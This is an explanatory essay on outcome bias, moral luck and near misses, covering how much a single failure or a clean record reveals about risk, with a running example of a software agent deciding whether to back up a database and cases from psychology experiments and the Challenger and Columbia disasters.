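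Luck in these experiments mostly protects careless people who do no harm, since careful people get little punishment whether or not they cause harm. A reviewer who followed the same rule would never penalise an agent that made a backup, which is reasonable. But the reviewer would penalise skipping a backup only when the data were lost, and so would let 49 out of 50 bad decisions pass.

### Punishing accidents to teach care

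Perhaps people punish bad luck because the punishment makes others more careful. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) studied this with real money. One player divides $10 with another by choosing and rolling one of three dice. The selfish die gives the roller everything on four of its six faces, an even split on one and nothing on the last. Another die favours an even split, and the third favours a generous one, but any die can produce any of the three results. The second player can then add up to $9 to the roller's earnings or take up to $9 away. The design separates the roller's intention, shown by the choice of die, from the result, which is left to chance.

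The second players responded more to the result than to the choice of die. Compared with an even split, a selfish result lowered their response by $4.29 on average. Choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one lowered it by $1.47. Of the 30 second players, 11 based their response only on the result, 14 based it on both the result and the choice of die, and none based it on the choice of die alone. The other five gave $9 whatever happened.

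Some of this could be an attempt to even out the money. To measure that, Cushman and colleagues had other pairs play with a single die that gave each result an equal chance, so the roller had no control. The selfish result still lowered the response, but only by $2.17. The researchers attribute the extra punishment in the main game to the roller's partial control.

Hindsight bias can't easily explain these results. Players knew the odds and committed to a response for all nine combinations of die and result before learning what had happened. They could compare lucky and unlucky rollers directly and still chose to treat them differently.

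Cushman and colleagues suggest that it can be worth teaching a lesson to someone who causes harm by accident, if that person can make the harm less likely next time. Justin Martin developed this idea in a dissertation, *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018). He found that people punish accidents less when the person who caused them had no control over what they did, as we would expect if punishment exists to change behaviour.

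Martin also compared punishing a partner with deciding whether to keep one. In an earlier paper, *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman used a game with two dice in which some players could fine or reward the roller, while others could switch to a new roller for the next round. They expected the decision to switch to depend only on which die the roller had chosen, since intentions predict future behaviour better than accidents do. The dissertation reports that accidental outcomes have almost no effect on how people choose partners. A company deciding whether to keep using an agent is in a similar position, and should consider whether the agent makes backups, not whether it has been lucky.

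The teaching explanation is plausible but partly a guess about how these habits evolved. Gibson (2026) objects that accounts focused on controlling partners neglect the need to choose good ones. In Gibson's view, this need may have mattered at least as much and would have made people pay attention to intentions from the start. Cushman's game was also anonymous and lasted one round, so nobody had a future partner to teach. The results show that people punish accidents, but not that punishment makes anyone more careful.

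### When the lesson becomes superstition

Punishing results can teach care if the learner is able to reduce the risk and can tell which action to change. The punishment must also be frequent or severe enough to outweigh the benefits of carelessness. Suppose an agent receives a penalty only when it loses data. Skipping the backup saves 10 minutes each time and leads to a penalty once in 50 changes on average, so the penalty must be equivalent to more than 500 minutes to make skipping worse than backing up. A penalty equivalent to 100 minutes would average only 2 minutes per change, and an agent that learned perfectly from it would learn to skip the backup.

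An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from a large enough penalty. The agent that lost the data also used a particular tool, worked at a particular time of day and changed the tables in a particular order. It may start avoiding the tool but keep skipping backups. If the next few changes go well, as they probably will, the new habit will seem to have worked.

In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner described a similar effect in hungry pigeons. He gave them food at fixed intervals, regardless of what they did, and reported that most began to repeat whatever they happened to be doing when the food arrived, such as turning in circles. He called this superstition, though later researchers questioned whether accidental reward explained the behaviour.

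Punishing a learner for harm it could not have prevented is even worse. If an agent makes a backup and a fire then destroys both copies, a penalty may teach it that backups do not help, or that it should refuse such tasks. A teacher who knows the cause can withhold the penalty or explain it. Human punishment usually comes with such an explanation, but a numerical reward alone has none.

### Lewis's penal lottery

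Punishing people according to results might be fair even if it is a poor way to teach risk judgement. The philosopher David Lewis considers this possibility in *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), where he asks why the law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder when the only difference may be the attacker's aim. Lewis imagines a court that convicts people of attempted murder and then makes them draw straws. Each person's chance of drawing a short straw matches the risk they imposed on the victim. Those who draw one get the full punishment for murder, and the others get a lighter one.

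In one sense the court treats equally guilty people equally, because it exposes them to the same risk of punishment. Lewis then suggests that existing law is a disguised lottery of this kind. The attempt itself takes the place of drawing straws, and the shooter loses if the bullet hits. Sally and John can be described as having taken the same gamble with other people's lives and their own freedom, which Sally lost. Lewis offers this as a possible justification but doesn't insist that such a lottery would be just. It won't satisfy someone who thinks that justice concerns what people suffer as well as the risks they face.

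Even if the lottery is fair, though, we could learn little about any one act from its results. Two agents that skip the backup at the same hazard rate have the same expected loss. But if only one loses its data, an observer judging by losses would think that agent had chosen terribly and the other had chosen well.

The lottery also distinguishes poorly between more and less reckless agents. If a third agent skips the backup on a fragile database where one change in ten corrupts the data, it faces five times the others' risk, as it should in a fair lottery. But if this agent and one of the others each make a single change, there is an 88% chance that neither loses any data. If exactly one of them does, there is about a 16% chance that it is the less reckless one.

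Lewis's court avoids this mistake because it decides guilt before anyone draws a straw. A person who draws a long straw goes free but is still convicted, and so knows that the act was wrong. An agent that learns only from results receives no such verdict when it skips the backup and nothing breaks, only the good result.

### Desert and training signals

Kneer and Machery distinguish what someone deserves from what would make them behave better, since punishment can serve purposes such as deterrence as well as reflect blame. A person can believe that Sally and John are equally to blame and still support a harsher sentence for Sally because it deters drunk driving. By contrast, Cushman suggested in Harvard Gazette's *What really matters* (2009) that people ask whether it might be fairer to focus on intent, even though punishing accidents comes naturally.

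An engineer choosing a reward for a software agent can judge it by the policy it produces, without settling whether the agent can deserve anything. The engineer could penalize the agent by 3,000 minutes whenever it loses data, or by 60 minutes whenever it skips a backup. If 1 in 50 skipped backups leads to data loss, the two penalties are equal in expectation, but the second doesn't depend on luck. To set it at 60, however, the engineer has to know that rate. The penalty for actual losses can be used when nobody knows the rate, but the agent may have to lose data several times before it learns to make backups.

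## What a single outcome reveals about a risk

If nobody knows how often a change corrupts the database, the agent has to estimate the rate partly from results, which can be very informative or useless. Drawing a card from Baron and Hershey's ordinary deck gives no information about the next draw. But with their mystery deck, someone who starts out thinking every proportion of red cards is equally likely should raise the chance of a second red card to about two thirds after drawing a red one, and lower it to about one third after drawing a black one.

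An outcome is evidence for one account of the facts over another to the extent that the first account made it more probable. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the likelihood ratio. With the ordinary deck there is only one account, so no card can favour a different one. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, proposes that courts use the same test and count a bad outcome in favour of one side only to the extent that it was more likely under that side's version of events than under the other's.

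### The rate, the agent and the decision

A reviewer who sees a corrupted database could change their mind about how often changes corrupt data, what the agent did or knew, or whether this decision was good. The corruption can be strong evidence on one of these questions and irrelevant to another.

Baron and Hershey point out that the information a result provides about the hazard rate is useful only for later decisions of the same kind, not for judging the choice already made.

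An outcome can also be evidence of facts about the decision-maker that a reviewer cannot see. Baron and Hershey call these facts actor information, and they think it reasonable to suspect a bad decision when the outcome is all anyone knows. A bad outcome can be much stronger evidence about an agent than a good one. Suppose half of all agents make backups, and a reviewer has no log of what this one did. If 3,000 minutes of work are lost, the agent must have skipped the backup, because a backup would have prevented the loss. If no work is lost, the probability that it skipped falls only from 50% to 49.5%.

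With a log, the result adds nothing on this point. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives the general rule, called the informativeness principle. An employer who cannot observe an employee's effort should make pay depend on an extra measure only if it adds information about what the employee did, beyond what existing measures show. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. Locking the door makes a break-in less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. The policyholder should therefore pay a fixed amount towards any break-in, as a reason to lock up, and the insurer should cover the rest, however large the damage. In the same way, a loss of 30,000 minutes is no better evidence of a skipped backup than a loss of 3,000.

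The principle also allows measures that the employee cannot influence. A manager's pay could depend on the firm's share price relative to similar firms', as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* suggests, because the comparison removes luck that the whole industry shared. Similarly, if other agents' changes failed on the same afternoon, a storage fault is more likely than one agent's clumsy editing. But Holmström warns against removing all shared luck. Oil executives should bear some of the effect of oil prices, since they decide how much to invest when prices move. Likewise, comparing agents with one another would excuse every agent that went ahead during a storage outage, even if all of them could have waited.

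In Holmström's model, the employer already knows how hard the employee will work, because the contract makes that effort worthwhile. The employer has nothing left to infer from the result, yet the best contract still rewards and punishes as though the employer were inferring effort. Penalising an agent for lost data can therefore be a sensible incentive even when the reviewer learns nothing new from the loss.

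Whether an outcome can bear on the quality of the decision itself is more disputed. Baron and Hershey give later information no direct role. The philosopher Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that the outcome can still be evidence about what information the decision-maker had and what it supported. In one of Hedden's examples, someone analysing data on a chemical cannot remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of getting cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. On learning that the person did get cancer, the analyst should become more confident in the first version, although the data have not changed. Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, argues similarly that a failed prediction is some evidence that it was never rational to expect the predicted event.

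Suppose the agent studied a long history of changes, concluded that 1 in 500 corrupted data, and skipped the backup. A reviewer with the same history thinks it equally likely to support a rate of 1 in 500 or 1 in 50. If the change then corrupts the data, the reviewer should be about 91% confident in 1 in 50, so the agent probably misread the history. The loss is evidence that the decision was bad when the agent made it, though it did not make the decision worse.

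This argument doesn't justify the ratings in Baron and Hershey's experiments, because the raters knew the odds. It does apply to many less tightly controlled studies, and Baron and Hershey seem to agree. *Judgment by Outcomes* (Lipshitz, 1995) reports that in 1992 they criticised research in this area for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Hedden also suggests that hiding outcomes from jurors may be a step in the wrong direction, though he concedes that people can revise their views too far. That is a fair objection to hiding a result from a reviewer permanently, but a weaker one to hiding it until the reviewer has given a first score, especially if anyone who then changes the score has to identify what the agent misread.

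### Updating the hazard rate

Bayesian updating specifies exactly how far one run should move the agent's estimate. The agent begins with a prior, which spreads its belief over the possible hazard rates. After each run, it multiplies its belief in each rate by the probability of the run's result under that rate, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. These rescaled beliefs are the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next run.

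For events that either happen or don't, a prior from the beta family reduces all this to counting. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that a Beta($a$, $b$) prior is equivalent to having already seen $a$ events in $a + b$ trials. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$. After $r$ events in $n$ further trials, the update is

$$\text{Beta}(a,\ b)\ \rightarrow\ \text{Beta}(a + r,\ b + n - r)$$

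Suppose the agent starts from Beta(1, 49), as if it had seen one corruption in 50 changes. The mean is still 1 in 50, but the agent is now unsure of the rate. It sees about a 15% chance that the rate is below 1 in 300, low enough that skipping the backup would be better. For a single decision only the mean matters, because the expected loss from skipping is proportional to the rate.

| Record so far | Estimated hazard rate | Expected cost of skipping the next backup |
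|---|---|---|
| No runs | 1 in 50 | 60 minutes |
| 1 clean run | 1 in 51 | 59 minutes |
| 1 corruption | 2 in 51 | 118 minutes |
| 34 clean runs | 1 in 84 | 36 minutes |
| 250 clean runs | 1 in 300 | 10 minutes |
| 1 corruption and 250 clean runs | 2 in 301 | 20 minutes |

One corruption nearly doubles the estimated risk of corruption, while one clean run barely changes it. After 250 clean runs in a row, skipping the backup would lose 10 minutes on average, which is as long as the backup takes. The agent therefore needs more than 250 clean runs before skipping saves time, or at least 550 if it has seen one corruption.

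The two results carry such different weight because the agent expected one of them and not the other. Take just two possible rates, 1 in 50 and 1 in 300. A corruption is six times as probable at the higher rate, whereas a clean run is only 1.7% less probable. About 106 clean runs are needed to cancel one corruption. (A record of clean and corrupted runs also leaves out partial failures, such as a change that damages a single row, which can be evidence too.)

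An agent that always makes a backup can learn how often changes corrupt the live data just as quickly as one that never does, because having a backup doesn't affect whether a change corrupts the data. Many other learners, however, see results only for the options they choose, which can distort their record.

### What a clean record is worth

If the true rate is 1 in 50, the chance of 34 clean runs in a row is about 50% (0.98^34 ≈ 0.5). An agent that gave up backups after 34 clean runs would therefore have about an even chance of adopting a habit that costs six times as much as making backups. If it waited for 251 clean runs, that chance would fall to about 0.6%.

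Doctors face the same problem with complications they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut known as the rule of three. After $n$ cases without the event, with $n$ above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. The 3 comes from asking how high the rate could be before a clean record became a 1 in 20 surprise:

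$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 34 clean runs the limit is 3/34, or about 9%. The agent may judge the risk to be low by then, but its record is still compatible with a rate of 8%, four times the original 1 in 50.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This describes how likely the record is, given a rate. The probability that the rate itself is below some figure also depends on the prior, so the 95% alone does not provide it.

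The limit is also the wrong number to use in a decision. The agent would need about 900 clean runs to bring it below 1 in 300, and it would keep making backups long after they had stopped saving time on average. Winkler and colleagues show that this kind of caution can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice gives 5.3%. The "conservative" figure made the test look less reliable and the disease less likely, so it was not the cautious choice for a parent. Winkler and colleagues recommend being candid about probabilities instead. An engineer who thinks that losing data is worse than losing 3,000 minutes should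 raise the 3,000 and leave the hazard rate alone.

Clean records become weaker evidence still as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. Each calculation compares one harm rate with another half as high, using 520 tests. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean record shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. At 1 in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3, and at 1 in 100,000 the record barely shifts the odds. When the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, a single harmful output nearly doubles the odds on that rate, and Kaur calculates that it provides about 266 times as much evidence as the clean record.

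The order reverses when harms are more common. Kaur finds that at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean record provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. The comparison is a little misleading, because at that rate both results suggest that the model is safer than expected. Someone who expected five harmful outputs in 520 tests and got one has reason to lower their estimate of the risk. Whether a failure is evidence of higher risk therefore depends on how many failures the agent had reason to expect.

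The number of future attempts matters too. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task and has failed ten tests at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 more attempts, counting each try at a milestone, before the record no longer guarantees at 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing is below 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it could make 10.

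### Priors, changing hazards and shared causes

The figure of 250 clean runs depends on the prior, and mostly on how many failures the prior counts. For any beta prior with a mean of 1 in 50, the agent needs more than $250a$ clean runs, where $a$ is that number of failures. An agent that has actually seen 10 corruptions in 500 changes has a Beta(10, 490) prior, with the same mean, and needs more than 2,500. An agent that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely starts from a mean of one half but needs only 299 clean runs.

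Winkler and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the prior in a medical case. A new contrast agent, used to make tissue show up on scans, had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. But the old contrast agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior built around that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%. When there have been no failures, the data do little to correct a bad prior, so the AI agent should say where its prior came from.

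Sometimes an assessor can't justify a full prior, only a partial belief such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the most pessimistic result from all the priors that fit the stated belief. This worst case is useful for certifying a vehicle, but the agent needs an average for the backup decision, so the method has the same drawback there as the rule of three.

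All these calculations give old runs the same weight as new ones. If someone upgrades the database software after 251 clean runs, the record describes a system that no longer exists. Work reviewed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses safe operation before a change as evidence about safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. An agent needs some reason to believe that, such as tests of the new version. If the hazard changes slowly, the agent could give each old run 1% less weight every time it adds a new one. Its record would then never count for more than 100 runs and its risk estimate would never fall below 1 in 150, so no clean streak would be long enough to justify skipping the backup.

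Runs that share a cause are a more serious problem, because they can make the record look like more evidence than it is. Suppose that one database in 50 sits on a damaged disk that corrupts every change, and the rest never fail. A change to a randomly chosen database still has a 1 in 50 chance of going wrong. But the first clean run on a particular database shows that its disk is undamaged, and the next 250 add nothing. When the agent moves to a new database, all 251 runs count as one observation, so its estimate of the risk should be 1 in 51, not the 1 in 301 it would get by counting each run separately.

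Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor, fixed for a whole series of attempts, decides whether all of them succeed. If the factor is favourable 1 time in 10, an agent will pass each of two milestones about 1 time in 10 when they are tested separately. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 100 chance of passing both, but the true chance is 1 in 10.

Real software failures do cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, mention inputs that lead a program into a region where it fails repeatedly, and a first failure that leaves the program in a damaged state. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but that in some scenarios a record with no failures should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few. If failures come in long clusters, a clean record may only mean that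 testing fell between them. A few isolated failures are evidence against clustering, so they make the successes around them more informative.

### A fault that nobody had modelled

Under the Beta(1, 49) prior, one corruption raises the estimate from 2% to about 4%. That increase is right if corruptions are unrelated accidents, but it can be much too small if the corruption exposed a fault.

Suppose the agent is 99% confident that changes to this database fail 1 time in 50, and allows a 1% chance of a defect that makes half of them fail. Its overall estimate of the risk that the next change fails is 2.5%. If a change then corrupts the data, the probability of a defect rises from 1% to 20%, because a defect would make this result 25 times as probable. The estimate for the next change rises to about 12%. After a second corruption it would be 43%, while the agent with the simple beta prior would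 have reached only 6%. Both agents follow Bayes' rule correctly, and their estimates differ because only the first agent allowed for a defect in advance.

An agent that had never thought of the defect has no probability for it to raise, so it has to change its model. The details of the failure then matter more than the fact that it happened. If the log shows that the tool cuts off any table with more than a million rows, one failure is enough for the agent to expect every change to a table that size to fail until someone repairs the tool. Its estimate for small tables need hardly move. If the log instead shows a defect that an engineer has since fixed, the corruption should count for less. An agent that only adds one to its tally of failures would underestimate the risk to large tables in the first case and overestimate the risk in the second.

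When one new fault is discovered, others may also remain. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that ecologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a species they haven't yet seen. The chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 200 runs have produced three kinds of failure, once each, the chance that the next run will produce a new kind is about 3 in 200.

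Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to AI agents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, which includes the deletion of an important database among its examples of known failures. Their method puts an upper limit on the probability of a failure unlike any seen before, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than simpler methods based on Good's estimate. The basic method needs independent tests that resemble the agent's eventual work, but an extension allows for a known difference between the tests and that work. Finding a new fault should usually raise the developer's estimate of the probability of a further surprise, because a surprise is more likely when many faults are still hidden, even though the true probability can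 only fall once that fault is no longer unknown.

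## Near misses and why they reassure people

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as events that have "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster but, by chance, do not". In a series of experiments, near misses usually made people less careful, unless something drew their attention to how close the harm had come. Near misses ought to make people more careful, because they warn of a danger without causing harm.

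### Luck and skill

Under this definition, disaster must have been a real possibility and luck must have prevented it. In an article for Engineers Ireland, the engineer Sean Brady describes the typical case as a system with a hidden fault that causes serious failure only under certain conditions, which by luck have not yet occurred.

The near misses that Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen discuss in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* are mainly small everyday failures that do no immediate harm and that hardly anyone remarks on. Brady describes one of their examples, complaints about cars accelerating out of control. These made up less than 10% of complaints about the Toyota Camry in 2000. Toyota introduced a new accelerator system in 2001, and in 2009 the share was almost 50%. That was the year of a fatal crash in a Lexus, which Toyota also makes. Publicity after the crash may account for some of the 2009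 figure, but each earlier complaint described a fault that could have killed someone.

In medicine, "near miss" often has a wider meaning. The US Institute of Medicine's 2004 report *Patient Safety* includes errors that did no serious harm because of chance, prevention or mitigation. For example, a patient might take an unsuitable drug and happen not to react (chance), a nurse might notice a lethal dose before giving it (prevention), or a doctor might give an antidote in time (mitigation).

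Whether skill or luck prevents harm, someone has still made an error, but skill is more likely to prevent harm the next time. A nurse who checks every prescription will probably catch the next lethal dose. If a patient was unharmed only because they happened not to react to a drug, the next patient may well react. To tell skill from luck, an investigator can estimate how often harm would follow if the same error happened a hundred times. Many cases involve both, such as when a nurse catches an error only because the ward is quiet that day.

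### A colleague's copy of the database

Suppose the agent skips the backup and the change corrupts the data. A colleague happens to have copied the database that morning to test a report, so the team restores the data at once and loses no time. If colleagues have a usable copy one time in ten, 500 changes without a backup would turn out like this on average:

| What happens | Number of changes | Minutes lost each time |
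|---|---|---|
| The change goes well | 490 | 0 |
| The data are corrupted, but a colleague has a copy | 1 | 0 |
| The data are corrupted and nobody has a copy | 9 | 3,000 |

The chance of a rescue lowers the expected time lost by skipping the backup from 60 minutes to 54, so spending 10 minutes on the backup is still much better.

The near miss has a return of 0, the same as a run in which nothing went wrong, and a pass-or-fail check of the final database would also score the two runs equally. But the near miss should raise the agent's estimate of the hazard rate, while the clean run should lower it. If the agent's earlier belief was equivalent to having seen one corruption in 50 changes, it should raise its estimate to 2 in 51 after the near miss, just as it would after losing the data. If it counts the near miss as a success, it will lower its estimate to 1 in 51.

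### How people rate a lucky manager

People tend to count near misses as successes. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure.

*How to Avoid Catastrophe* describes the case of Chris, a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, Chris skips a peer review and does not investigate a possible design flaw. In one version, the craft launches without trouble and sends back its data. In another, the flaw causes a problem after launch, but the craft can still transmit because of a lucky alignment with the sun. In the last version, the same problem occurs, but the alignment is unlucky and the craft is lost.

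Participants rated Chris similarly after the success and the near miss, but their ratings after the failure were significantly different. No sensible standard produces this pattern. Someone who judged only the decisions would have rated Chris the same in all three versions. Someone who took the flaw as a sign that Chris should have investigated would have rated the near miss like the failure, because the same flaw was present in both and only the position of the sun differed.

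Dillon and Tinsley argue that when nobody holds a manager to account for a near miss, both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn. Outcome bias then rewards a poor decision and also keeps people from seeing the fault that the near miss revealed.

### Felt risk and calculated risk

Dillon and Tinsley's later experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do next. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* describes one in which participants operated a rover on Mars and decided each day whether to drive. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely, and that such a storm had a 40% chance of causing catastrophic wheel failure. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. About three quarters of this near-miss group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

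In their second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave the two groups nearly the same materials. Both groups saw the same failure data, but only the near-miss group saw a final paragraph about the earlier escapes.

That paragraph could have been a good reason to drive. If each storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, for example, the rover would survive three storms only about 22% of the time, so surviving all three would suggest that 40% was too high. But the participants who chose to drive still said that the risk of failure was 40%, and were more comfortable with that risk.

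Dillon and Tinsley distinguish calculated risk, the statistical probability of failure that a person would report or work out, from felt risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems. Near misses appear to lower felt risk without necessarily lowering calculated risk. The researchers suggest that felt risk comes from associations, such as memories of storms that ended well, while people reach calculated risk by following rules.

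This explanation assumes that participants meant what they said. As in Baron and Hershey's experiments, people may not believe the odds they read, and someone could repeat the 40% while doubting that it applies to a rover that has been so lucky.

Later work offers more specific explanations. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near miss became more optimistic in general, and this made them less likely to protect themselves against a hurricane. Their general willingness to take risks did not change. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, Kirshner (2021) attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the details of one case.

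These explanations suggest different remedies. Telling people the right probability should help if they have the wrong one, but will do little if they already know it and feel safe anyway. Dillon's *Close encounters* takes the second view and recommends that officials describe the harm a storm could have done as well as giving its probability. A software agent could fail in the same way if it correctly records the hazard rate as 1 in 50 but bases its choice more on a vivid note about the last lucky run than on that number.

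### Disasters that almost happened

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that people who had information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance and less willing to evacuate. According to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, the effect on insurance appeared among both the general public and people with a professional interest in risk, and some participants chose no cover at all.

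The same near miss can also frighten people. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung, 2021), a study of near misses in radiation oncology, describes how staff can interpret one event as either "we avoided failure" or "we nearly failed". In Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's 2012 experiments, participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk the next time, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

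The researchers found this pattern in decisions about leaving home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise. Dillon calls a near miss that reassures people resilient and one that alarms them vulnerable. These labels describe how people interpret the event, and the system may be equally strong in both cases. For instance, when a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can conclude that hurricanes rarely hit the city or that only luck saved them.

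In a 2015 experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, some participants received no information about earlier storms, which provided a baseline for ordinary caution. People who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than this group, and fewer than people who read about a near miss with obvious signs of harm. Reading about the harmless escape therefore made people less careful, and the reminder of harm removed that effect.

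For the database agent, the equivalent would be two notes about the same run. In the first, the change corrupted the data but the team recovered everything. In the second, the change destroyed the data, and the team recovered them only because a colleague happened to be testing a report. Both notes are true, but only the second shows that the recovery depended on luck.

### Real money and real storms

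Most of these experiments used hypothetical choices, although the materials for the 2008 study describe payoffs for students. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, used real money throughout. They gave 160 participants a wheel with 18 fields, one of which would cost an uninsured player 18 units, or €14.40 if that round counted for payment. Participants knew the odds and could buy or sell insurance before each spin. A near-loss was a spin that stopped on a field next to the losing one.

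When participants stated privately what the insurance was worth to them, near-losses made no significant difference. When they traded with one another after a near-loss, buyers offered about 0.26 units more for insurance with a fair price of 1 unit, whereas reassurance would have lowered their offers. Heinrich and colleagues attribute the increase to uncertainty about what other traders would do, though seeing everyone's bids may also have contributed.

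These results count against any general rule that near misses make people reckless. They count less against the idea that interpretation matters, because when a wheel stops one field away from a loss, it is obvious that the loss almost happened. Heinrich and colleagues mention this possibility but call it speculative. They also cite an experiment by Wu and others in which people became more cautious when a wheel stopped just before the losing field, and less cautious when it stopped just after. The wheel was equally close to the loss in both cases, but passing the losing field may feel like an escape.

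Evidence from real storms is mixed too. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that this evacuation only slightly influenced whether people left for Hurricane Fran later that year. House prices suggest that near misses can even cause alarm. Researchers often study homes that a flood narrowly missed, so that damage cannot explain a fall in price. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite an estimated drop of about 8.3% for homes in Pitt County, North Carolina, after Hurricane Floyd.

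Other field evidence suggests that near misses reassure people. Heinrich and colleagues cite data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck let their insurance lapse. But some of them may have bought too much insurance after an earlier scare, so dropping it could have been a sensible correction. The experiments are better evidence that near-miss information can change a decision, but they don't establish how often it does so outside the laboratory, or in which direction.

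### How a warning becomes normal practice

A single near miss may leave people worried, but a series of them can make the danger seem ordinary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for hot gas to damage them. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and judged it tolerable, and the flights continued. When later flights came back with more damage, engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, and so came to accept more. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following the rules, and no single decision looked reckless to them. Literary Hub's *how we prepare for the worst case scenario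 or fail to* says that an organisation starts to see a near miss as normal if it does not immediately cause a catastrophe.

NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, as Brady explains. Engineers had designed its heat protection assuming that debris would never hit it, but video and inspections showed strikes on flight after flight. The strikes worried engineers at first, but the shuttles kept returning, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam the size of a briefcase struck the left wing during launch, and Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven crew.

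Brady recommends paying attention to deviations, the differences between how a system should perform and how it does. People can argue about whether a harmless foam strike is a failure, but it is plainly a deviation if the design allowed for no foam strikes. In the backup example, corrupted data are a deviation even if a colleague has a copy. A team that records only lost data could, after several rescues, come to regard asking around for copies as its normal recovery procedure.

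Tinsley wrote in 2023 that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. This does not mean that most near misses lead to disaster. Investigators who work backwards from disasters leave out every system that had similar near misses but never failed. To learn how strongly a near miss predicts disaster, they would also have to study those systems.

### When survival is evidence of resilience

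An engineer might reasonably object that some systems survive because they are strong. Survival is evidence of strength, but only if the danger tested the system's protection. An owner whose house stands undamaged through the full force of a hurricane has good reason to trust it in the next storm of that strength, but would have learned nothing about the house if the hurricane had turned away at the last minute.

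After a near miss, people need to know how much protection was left. On one shuttle flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and tests suggested the ring would fail only if the erosion reached the full radius. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected that reasoning because the design allowed for no erosion at all. The damage was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not assume the erosion would stop at a third next time.

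Past success is also weaker evidence when the next attempt takes place under different conditions. The commission found signs of heat damage to the O-rings after only 3 of 20 flights with joints at about 19°C or warmer, but after all four flights at about 17°C or colder. Challenger launched when the air was about 2°C. The pattern of damage was a warning about launching in the cold, and the earlier safe returns were weak evidence that the joints would hold at that temperature.

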